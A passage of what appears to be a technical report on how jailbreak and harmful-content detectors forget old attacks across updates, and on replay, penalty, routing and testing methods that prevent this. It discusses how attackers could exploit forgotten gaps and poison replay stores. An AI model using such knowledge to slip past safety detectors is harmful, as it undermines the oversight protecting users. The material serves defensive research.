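| ℓ∞ | 88.0 | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 46.7 | 7.7 |
| ReColor | 90.4 | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 42.3 | 2.5 |

The classifier's resistance to StAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.2% and then to 3.9%. Its resistance to ℓ2 dropped by 24 points in the first update but recovered fully in the next, when the classifier trained on the related ℓ∞ attack. Training on one attack category can evidently improve resistance to another if the two are similar enough.

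The last two columns correspond roughly to the two loss formulas. If each attack were equally common, the final classifier would be right 42.3% of the time, better than before any updates. Against an attacker who picks the best attack for each image, it would be right only 2.5% of the time. This is lower than the 3.9% for StAdv alone because the classifier gets some images right under StAdv but wrong under another attack.

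The best training method can depend on whether an owner averages accuracy across attacks or uses accuracy on the worst attack. When Dai and colleagues trained on all four attacks together and minimised the average loss, mean accuracy was 54.5% and worst-attack accuracy was 30.4%. Minimising the loss from the worst attack instead left the mean almost unchanged at 54.2% but raised worst-attack accuracy to 37.4%. Their sequential method, which replays old attacks and adds a penalty, had the highest mean, 58.9%, but its worst-attack accuracy was lower, at 34.9%.

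The penalty is proportional to the average over training images x of

max over altered versions x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖,

where h gives the classifier's raw outputs. It discourages the classifier from changing its outputs much when an attack alters the image. Dai and colleagues prove that the difference in loss between two attacks cannot exceed an amount that depends mainly on how far each attack moves these outputs. With the penalty but no replay, accuracy on StAdv after the third training stage was 47.3% instead of 11.2%, and after the fourth it was 25.8% instead of 3.9%. So the penalty slowed the forgetting without stopping it.

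Their formal goal also gives the defender time to respond. During a grace period after a new attack appears, the loss may reach one limit, and after that it must stay below a stricter one. Both limits apply to the worst attack known so far. A forgotten old attack gets no new grace period, which seems a sensible requirement for harmful-content detectors too.

Other image experiments found similar losses. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) reports forgetting for every attack sequence length and order it tested, apparently more when difficult attacks came before easy ones. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), fine-tuning against individual attacks lowered the summed accuracy across attacks.

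These results may overstate how much a detector would forget about stored jailbreaks. Dai and colleagues reran each attack on every new version of the classifier, so the attack could adjust to the changes. Their figures therefore combine forgetting with the attacker's response to it. Aslami and colleagues instead kept each old attacker fixed, which is closer to testing a detector on stored prompts.

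Dai and colleagues' experiment has no natural control either. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by ten points in the first update and later recovered, but these images were not a rare category that disappeared from the data. Every update contained altered versions of ordinary training images, so the classifier kept training on the same kinds of content.

### The closest comparisons

*Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2023) measured forgetting on attacked and unaltered images in the same network. The network learned groups of CIFAR-10 classes one after another, training on attacked images and replaying a small store of old ones. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a simple replay method lost on earlier groups.

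| Stored images | Network told which group an image belongs to? | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Yes | 10.2 | 36.9 |
| 200 | No | 80.6 | 69.6 |
| 5,120 | Yes | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| 5,120 | No | 37.7 | 41.7 |

The network lost more accuracy on attacked images than on unaltered ones in three of the four cases. The exception was the case where it had no replay and wasn't told the group. There it lost 91.9 points on unaltered images and 69.7 on attacked ones, possibly only because it was more accurate on unaltered images to begin with and so had more to lose. Its final accuracies were 19.3% and 15.7%, about what it would get by recognising only the last of five groups, so it had forgotten nearly everything of both kinds.

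Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024) also report, in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, that networks easily lose their resistance to attacks when they learn new tasks. Together with Mi and colleagues' results, this is some evidence that resistance to attacks is more fragile than ordinary accuracy. It may not apply to jailbreak detectors, because an attacked image is an ordinary image with small changes calculated to fool the network, whereas a jailbreak template and a question about gambling are entirely different texts.

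Mi and colleagues also found that training on attacked images made the network forget unaltered ones faster. With 200 stored images, forgetting rose from 60.0 to 80.6 points when the network was not given each image's group, and from 5.0 to 10.2 when it was. They attribute this to attacks making new images look like ones from old classes, so the correction pushes harder against the old classes.

Something similar could happen in a harmful-content detector. If it scores a disguised attack at 0.05 and a plainly worded harmful request at 0.6, the errors that drive the updates are 0.95 and 0.4. Each example raises the scores of texts that share its features, and the disguised attack does so more than twice as strongly. This would probably first cause false alarms on harmless text. Detection of old attacks might get worse later, if the owner then trained on many harmless examples to reduce the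 false alarms.

Among studies of harmful-content detectors, Ming and colleagues' comes closest to comparing adversarial and natural categories, because Sangfor's detector learned three disguises and three subjects. It forgot about equally little of both, so little that a difference would hardly have shown up. Disguises and subjects also don't match adversarial and natural categories exactly, because people can deliberately spread false territorial claims.

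*Learn to Adapt* (2022) tests how well security systems detect ordinary and adversarial drift, but it doesn't measure what they forget. No published experiment appears to have trained a harmful-content detector on a natural and an adversarial category of similar size and difficulty, then tested it on both after the same later updates. It is therefore unclear which kind a detector forgets faster. There is better evidence that a category's similarity to the new data affects forgetting, whatever the sender intended.

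### Whether attacks and forgetting could form a cycle

If attackers notice what a detector has forgotten, updates could lead to a cycle. Suppose an update trains the detector to catch attack B but makes it forget attack A. Attackers return to A, the owner retrains the detector on new examples of A, and the detector forgets B. Each update would pass a test on the current attack.

This could happen only if the updates consisted mostly of current attacks and the attackers found each gap before the owner did. With weekly updates, going from A to B and back would take at least two weeks. It would take much longer if attackers learned about gaps mainly from public forums, or if the guarded model itself had come to resist A.

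Parts of the cycle have appeared in experiments. Knapińska and Furdek's detector for optical networks lost accuracy whenever a known attack came back, although the researchers set the schedule and no attacker was looking for gaps. Aslami and colleagues suggest that their attackers may have exploited forgetting, because another attacker, trained against all the earlier detectors at once, behaved differently. But they did not test whether retraining the detector on a returning early attacker would make it forget the later ones.

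Relearning a threat should also get easier each time it returns. Ming and colleagues' system stores the rules it wrote for checking examples of each threat, so it can reuse them if the threat recurs. Keeping the old training examples should prevent most of the cycle. Aslami and colleagues' detector caught at least 98.8% of the learned attackers' moves when it trained on all the attacks together.

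That detector still caught only 21.7% of the moves by the attacker trained against all the earlier detectors. Preventing forgetting takes away attackers' easiest option, reusing an old method, but they can still look for a new one.

The main evidence against a fast cycle is the slow drift that Piet and colleagues observed. A detector still caught about 95% of jailbreaks after nine months without an update, and it should have done worse if attackers had been switching to unfamiliar methods every few weeks. But because it was never updated, it had not forgotten old attacks and would have had no trouble with them if they came back. It also never blocked any of the people whose jailbreaks are in the dataset, so they had no chance to respond to its weaknesses.

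## Methods that keep rare categories, and tests that show whether they worked

Cumulative retraining is the simplest protection against forgetting, and for a text detector it can take little compute. Ming and colleagues add roughly 2,000 to 2,800 examples per threat to an archive that began with about 200,000. At seven threats a month, the archive would double in about a year, and the training step would then take about twelve hours instead of six.

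Keeping every example doesn't guarantee that the detector learns from the rare ones. Sangfor trains for 1.5 passes through the data in batches of 12, so a category with 30 of 215,000 examples would appear in about 45 of 27,000 training steps. That may be enough for an attack that resembles others in the archive, but an attack in an unfamiliar cipher probably needs more. The archive also keeps wrong labels, including labels that were correct until the policy changed.

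### A minimum quota for every category

A quota reserves a number of training examples for each category, however old or infrequent it is. The owner chooses a quota q and keeps a store by these rules:

1. If a new example's category has fewer than q examples in the store, add it.
2. Otherwise, let n be the number of examples of that category that have arrived so far. Keep the new one with probability q/n, and if it stays, delete a randomly chosen stored example of the same category.
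3. At each update, train on the new batch together with the whole store.

The second rule gives every example seen so far in a category the same chance of being in the store. More importantly for rare attacks, examples from other categories can't replace theirs. If q is 50, a burst of 40 examples stays in the store permanently.

Chrysakis and Moens (2020) introduced a related method, class-balancing reservoir sampling, in *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data*. It fills one memory of fixed size. Once the memory is full, a new example from a small class replaces a random example from the largest class. They report that on highly imbalanced data this beat earlier ways of choosing what to store, across several datasets and network designs. The fixed size is a drawback for a detector, because each new category leaves less room for the others. A memory of 10,000 examples can hold 50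 from each of 200 categories, but only 25 from each of 400.

With a fixed quota per category, the store grows instead as categories are added. Fifty examples for each of 200 categories is 10,000 examples, about 5% of Sangfor's original archive, and would add about 18 minutes to its six-hour training step. The proportional increase in training time would be larger with continued fine-tuning. If an update brings 2,500 new examples, four fifths of the training data would be old.

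A quota treats all of a category's examples as equally informative, a weakness that *D-CBRS* (2022) points out in class-balancing reservoir sampling. If "encoded text" is one category and 96% of its examples are in Base64, a store of 50 will contain about two examples from all other encodings combined. The owner can make each encoding its own category, but the store will then need to be larger.

Many examples also belong to several categories at once, including 35.17% of the unsafe examples in the benchmark that accompanies *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling* (2020) reports destructive forgetting in data where examples can have several labels and some labels are rare. A request for gambling help in classical Chinese counts towards both the gambling quota and the classical Chinese quota, but fifty examples of each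 could still include none that combine the two.

Quotas can also be unequal. *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data with Kullback-Leibler-loss based replay buffer updates* steers the store towards a target mix of classes, and a detector's owner could use the same idea to give more room to attacks that would do more harm. The meaning of "balanced" also needs checking in published results. Ariffin and colleagues call their store class-balanced, but by their description it keeps the same percentage of each class, so small classes have no guaranteed minimum.

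A store of past examples is an attractive target for attackers because every update uses it. When Ariffin and colleagues gave every stored example a wrong label, their detector's accuracy fell from 99.95% to about 0.5%, even though the store held only 1% of each class. In a subtler attack, they altered the timing features of some stored examples and labelled them benign. Accuracy stayed above 97%, but in the six tests with valid estimates, at least 95% of attack traffic with the same timing passed as benign. A store of 10,000 prompts is small enough for people to check by hand, which would take about 167 hours at one prompt a minute.

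### When the detector memorises the store

Replaying the same few examples at every update can teach the detector those prompts instead of the attack. Suppose the small detector from earlier gives any encoded text a score of w + b, where w is the weight for encoding and b is the bias. It can also give a weight u to some phrase that appears only in the stored attacks. The scores are then

- stored attack: w + b + u
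- new encoded attack: w + b
- harmless encoded text: w + b

Training on harmless encoded text pushes w + b below zero, while replay can keep the stored attacks' scores above zero by raising u. The detector then still catches every stored attack but misses a new one with the same disguise.

Replaying stored attacks does little to reverse forgetting once the detector already scores those attacks close to 1. Training on a harmful example pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the detector assigns to the example being harmful. That factor is 0.18 when p is 0.82 and only 0.001 when p is 0.999.

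A detector is more likely to memorise examples when a category has too few to fill its quota. Filling 50 places from five examples means showing each one ten times per pass. In continued fine-tuning, the repetitions add up across versions, so an example shown once in each weekly update is shown 52 times in a year. Training each version from the base model avoids this build-up.

The owner can check whether the detector has memorised the replayed attacks by keeping some examples of each category out of training and testing it on them. If it catches all the replayed attacks but only 60% of the held-out ones, it has probably memorised the replayed ones. Varying the harmful requests, as in Piet and colleagues' dataset, helps prevent this, although a detector could still memorise the template around them.

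### Penalties for changing the detector

If privacy rules force an owner to delete old conversations, a penalty can preserve some of their influence on the next update. Elastic weight consolidation, which did poorly in the malware tests, adds a cost for changing parameters that mattered to the old version:

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ_i F_i · (θ_i − θ_i*)²

θ_i* is the old value of parameter i, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and F_i measures how strongly that parameter affects the old version's outputs on old data. The owner has to compute F before deleting the data. In the small detector, F_i is the average of p(1 − p)·x_i² over the old examples.

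Because F is an average, it mostly protects common categories. Ariffin and colleagues estimated it from 4,096 examples, and a category that makes up 0.1% of the data would supply about four of them. Attacks the detector recognises with confidence also add little to F. An example with p = 0.99 contributes 0.01 to the average, compared with 0.15 for one with p = 0.82, although its score must also fall further before the detector misses it.

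A method called learning without forgetting penalises changes in the outputs instead. In its simplest form, training minimises

L_new(θ) + α · (average over new inputs of the KL divergence between the old and new versions' outputs).

This needs no old data, but the penalty acts only on texts in the new batch. Suppose the batch contains harmless encoded text that the old version scored at 0.82. The label pulls the score towards 0 and the penalty pulls it back towards 0.82, and they balance at

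p = 0.82 · α/(1 + α),

which is 0.27 when α is 0.5 and 0.55 when α is 2. If the detector cannot tell encoded attacks from harmless encoded text, the weaker penalty makes it miss the attacks and the stronger one makes it keep blocking harmless text. Neither setting teaches it the difference.

The owner could compute the same penalty on stored attacks, but that is replay with the old version's scores as labels, and it also preserves the old version's mistakes.

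The table compares these methods in Ariffin and colleagues' network-traffic tests after the last of four updates, each of which included benign traffic. The last column comes from a separate test with three other network designs.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Accuracy with other designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 77.1% | 0.354 | 75.8–77.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 77.0% | 0.349 | 83.5–92.3% |
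| Learning without forgetting | 78.3% | 0.583 | 83.7–93.8% |
| Replay of 10% | 99.9% | 0.996 | 96.6–97.9% |

In the main test, penalising parameter changes did not help, and penalising output changes preserved only some of the attack classes. Both penalties worked better in the separate test. This may be partly because the researchers limited the common classes to 50,000 training examples each, but they also prepared the data differently. Replay did best in both tests, so penalties look like a fallback for owners who cannot keep old examples.

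### Generating examples of old attacks

An owner who has only a few examples of an attack can generate more, as Sangfor does. Generating examples for 200 categories from 30 samples each would require storing only 6,000 samples. Sangfor's system takes about eight hours to generate and check 4,000 examples. At that rate, 50 fresh examples for each of 200 categories would take about 20 hours. Using new examples at every update would make it harder for the detector to memorise them.

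For each threat, Ming and colleagues' system writes specific criteria for judging whether an example labelled harmful is harmful. It also checks that a new disguise appears across all ten harm categories, and that 20 to 30% of the benign examples in that disguise are deliberately close to the boundary with harmful content. Batches that fail these checks go back for repair.

Language models sometimes refuse to write attacks, which is partly why Ming and colleagues use three models. When Pal and colleagues built a test set for Uber's system, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to write the attacks, so the team filled in templates with names, addresses and sums of money. Templates are reproducible, but a detector can learn their fixed wording.

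Generated examples may also miss what makes an attack work. A model that handles a cipher poorly might produce text that only resembles the cipher. Rewriting cannot reproduce attacks that software has optimised against a particular model, so the owner has to run the software again. The owner should test on real examples wherever possible, because synthetic tests from the same generator will lack whatever it fails to produce.

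### Specialised detectors behind a router

The owner can also avoid retraining the weights that detect old attacks. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* proposed a system called RouteGuard in May 2026, with five specialised detectors for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. Another model, the router, sends each conversation to one or more detectors, or to none if it seems safe. To add a domain, the owner trains one new detector, leaves the others unchanged and updates the router.

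The largest version of RouteGuard had a macro F1 of 70.99 for naming harm categories, compared with 70.54 for the best single detector. For separating harmful from benign, the scores were 91.48 and 91.38. These gains are too small to justify the design on their own. An experiment that added the five domains one at a time supports it better. Single detectors fine-tuned on each new domain in turn became worse at naming categories, while RouteGuard preserved its performance better.

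Freezing the specialised detectors moves the risk of forgetting to the router. If the router sends a share r of a category's prompts to a detector that can recognise them, and that detector catches a share e, then

recall ≈ r · e.

If the router sends 95% of a category's examples to the right specialised detector, and that detector catches 95% of those, the system catches about 90% of the category. If an update to the router cuts the share sent to the right detector to 60%, recall drops to 57%, although no specialised detector has changed. Testing the specialised detectors separately would not reveal this drop.

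The router therefore still needs old data. In the experiment, the researchers updated it with a 20% sample from all the domains. If such a sample is random, a category with ten examples has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of being left out completely.

There is weak evidence that routers miss some harmful prompts even without forgetting. The smallest version of RouteGuard named categories better than a single fine-tuned detector built on a model of the same size (macro F1 of 67.76 against 62.65), but it was slightly worse at separating harmful prompts from benign ones (F1 of 88.67 against 89.81).

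RouteGuard also divides the work by subject, but a new disguise can be used with any subject. A request in classical Chinese might be about hacking, fraud or self-harm, so the owner would have to update several detectors, or add one for the disguise and train the router to recognise it.

### Written policies beside a fixed detector

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, May 2026) leaves the detector's weights unchanged and stores corrections as written policies. When users report mistakes, a language model turns the reports into general statements, for example that sharing public information is acceptable even for people in confidential jobs. Where similar cases have different labels, the system adds narrower rules. For each new input, it retrieves the most similar policies and puts them in the detector's prompt.

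This raised macro F1 from 0.818 to 0.962, averaged over three benchmarks of privacy decisions and harmful agent behaviour. When the researchers reversed 20% of the reported labels, the score was still 0.917. Much of this robustness came from a rule that withholds general policies backed by little evidence; without that rule, the score was 0.854.

That rule could work against rare attacks. If a policy has s confirmations and c contradictions, its confidence is a low quantile of the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + c), which describes how accurate the policy might be. With no contradictions, the 5% quantile is

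0.05^(1/(1+s)),

or 0.47 after three confirmations and 0.76 after ten. If the owner sets the threshold at 0.7, the system ignores the policy until it has eight confirmations, and a rare attack might take years to supply them.

A policy can also stop working while it is still in the store. The system retrieves only a few policies at a time, so newer ones on similar subjects can displace the right one. It may also miss the right policy when a disguised prompt doesn't resemble the policy's wording. At each refresh, the system merges similar policies and keeps the evidence collected in use only for statements that survive the merge, so a reworded policy can fall back below the threshold. If the system retrieves nothing, it relies on the fixed detector alone, which can still catch whatever it caught before.

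Dependence on user reports may be a bigger problem for jailbreaks. In the experiments, the system received a correction for every mistake it made that day, but someone whose jailbreak has just worked has no reason to report it.

People can also revise the rules a detector follows. Pal and colleagues at Uber built a system that uses a general language model to compare each message with a written list of what the chatbot is for. After one revision of the list, the system blocked 93.5% of out-of-scope messages, up from 83.3%. It let through 4.7% of all unacceptable messages, down from 9.9%, with almost no change in false blocks. Adding a second list, of forbidden requests, raised false blocks from 3.6% to 8.2% and slightly lowered overall accuracy. The team chose the edits by studying errors on the same benchmark it then used for scoring, though it also reports a check on held-out data.

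A single edit to a list of allowed requests can immediately make the system miss a category of attack. Suppose someone widens "send a message to a colleague" to "send a message" because the system keeps blocking legitimate requests. A request to forward private data to an outsider may now match the list. The owner might not think to rerun the old tests, because nobody has retrained anything.

Replacing the model that applies the rules is also an update. Uber's chosen model approved 15% of one set of attacks, while a smaller model approved 7% of them but blocked many more legitimate requests.

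Automatic editing could remove the rule for a rare category. Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, describe a system that writes its own rules from 100 labelled conversations. It deletes rules that never trigger, merges similar ones and accepts an edit only if overall F1 does not fall. The number of rules fell from 23 to 6 while F1 rose from 82% to 93%. On held-out conversations, F1 was 91%. But if a category makes up 1% of conversations, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing none of it. In that case, the category's rule would probably never trigger, and the system could delete it without changing F1.

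### A release rule that small losses can pass

Sangfor releases a new version only if it reaches an F1 of at least 95 on the new category and no earlier category falls by more than 5 points compared with the deployed version. If F1 on the new category is below 90, the system generates new training data. In the remaining cases, it applies the corrective reinforcement learning described earlier and tests again. A threat that fails twice goes to human staff.

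Because the rule compares each version only with the last one, small losses can accumulate. Suppose F1 on encoded text starts at 98 and falls by 4 points with each release. After five releases it is 78, even though each release passed. Sangfor's system handled 14 threats in about two months. If each threat led to one release, the rule would permit a total loss of up to 70 points over that period.

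The published scores show nothing this bad. The clearest decline, 4.3 points over two releases on the reproduced classical-Chinese attacks, would also have stayed within a limit of 5 points below the best earlier score. That limit would stop the steady decline in the invented example at the second release. But the best of many noisy scores is partly luck, so a fixed minimum for each category may be easier to apply.

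A limit on the drop in F1 also allows a larger drop in recall. On a test set that contains only harmful prompts, F1 falls from 97 to 92 when recall falls from 94% to 85%. The rule also protects only categories that have their own test sets, and an old jailbreak among the original 200,000 records may not have one.

### How many test prompts a category needs

Suppose a detector catches all n test prompts from a category. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for m gives approximately

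m = 3/n.

After 50 prompts without a miss, the owner can be 95% confident that the detector's miss rate is below about 6%. The bound falls to about 3% after 100 prompts without a miss and about 1% after 300. These figures assume independent prompts, so 50 copies of one template with different requests inside are weak evidence about other wordings of the same trick.

Detecting a change between two versions usually takes more. If the owner tests each version on a separate sample, the number of prompts needed per version is approximately

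n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new recall. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which statisticians call 80% power. For a fall from 95% to 85%, the formula gives 137, and a slightly more exact one gives 140.

Testing both versions on the same prompts can take fewer prompts than testing each on a separate set, because only the prompts on which they disagree affect the comparison. If the update made no real difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. Six disagreements would then all go the same way with probability 2 · (1/2)^6, or about 3%, so six new misses and no new catches are significant at the 5% level.

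| Fall in recall | Separate samples, prompts per version | Same prompts, if the new version corrects no old misses |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 75% | 49 | 37 |
| 95% to 85% | 140 | 76 |
| 95% to 90% | 435 | 155 |

The last column shows the best case. For the fall from 95% to 85%, the owner needs about 108 prompts if 12% of all the prompts are new misses and 2% are new catches. If the two versions' errors are unrelated, the new version misses 15% of the prompts that the old one caught, so about 14% of all the prompts are new misses and 4% are new catches. The owner then needs about 143 prompts, so pairing doesn't reduce the number needed.

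Testing 200 categories this way would take roughly 15,000 to 29,000 prompts, more than the 10,000 in the replay store. The owner cannot use the same prompts for training, and a category with only 50 examples has too few for both. If the owner trains on 30 and tests on 20, catching all 20 shows only that the miss rate is probably below 14%.

With many categories, some will seem to change by chance. If the owner tests 50 unchanged categories at the 5% level, the expected number of false alarms is 50 × 0.05, or 2.5. About half of these will be apparent improvements if the test looks for changes in both directions. The chance of at least one false alarm is 92% if the tests are independent, so an owner who blocked a release after any alarm would rarely release anything.

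Testing each category at the 0.1% level keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but raises the number of prompts needed per version from 140 to about 306. Retesting only the flagged categories on fresh prompts requires fewer prompts overall, and a second test at the 5% level leaves an average of 0.125 false alarms per release. But a real fall must then show up in both tests, so with 80% power in each, the owner detects it only 64% of the time.

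### Thresholds at equal false positive rates

Comparisons between the old and new versions of a detector are fair only if both have the same false positive rate. Suppose the old version catches 90% of encoded attacks and flags 0.1% of benign traffic, while the new version, at the same threshold, catches 92% but flags 1%. If the owner raises the new version's threshold to bring its false positive rate down to 0.1%, it might catch only 70% of encoded attacks, fewer than the old version.

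Setting such a threshold takes many benign prompts. Ten false positives among 10,000 benign prompts give a measured rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000 prompts and the same measured rate, the range narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%.

A new version can have the same overall false-positive rate as the old one and still flag too much benign text of one kind. If harmless encoded text makes up 0.01% of benign traffic, the new version could flag all of it and barely change the overall rate, while its recall on encoded attacks would look excellent. The test set therefore needs benign prompts that match each attack category, as Sangfor's categories have in training.

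### New variants of old attacks

A frozen test set lets developers compare detector versions released months apart, because the prompts stay the same. But it contains only the variants known when it was frozen. A detector may keep catching those, perhaps because the replay store contains similar ones, while getting worse at catching newer variants. A decline of this kind on the reproduced attacks did not show up in Sangfor's own classical-Chinese test set.

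The owner can keep the frozen set and collect or generate fresh variants before each release, then run the old and new versions of the detector on both sets. If the new version misses fresh variants that the old one catches, the update has made the detector worse in a way that the frozen set may not show. If both versions miss them, the attack has changed and the detector needs new training data. The owner has to repeat the optimisation against the new version for attacks that software optimises against one detector.

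A frozen set also becomes less reliable the more often the team uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a bad version has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the team retrains and tests again after each failure, and each new version is equally bad, the chance that one passes is 36% within two attempts and 67% within five. A second set of prompts, which the team uses only on versions that have already passed, would catch many of these bad versions.
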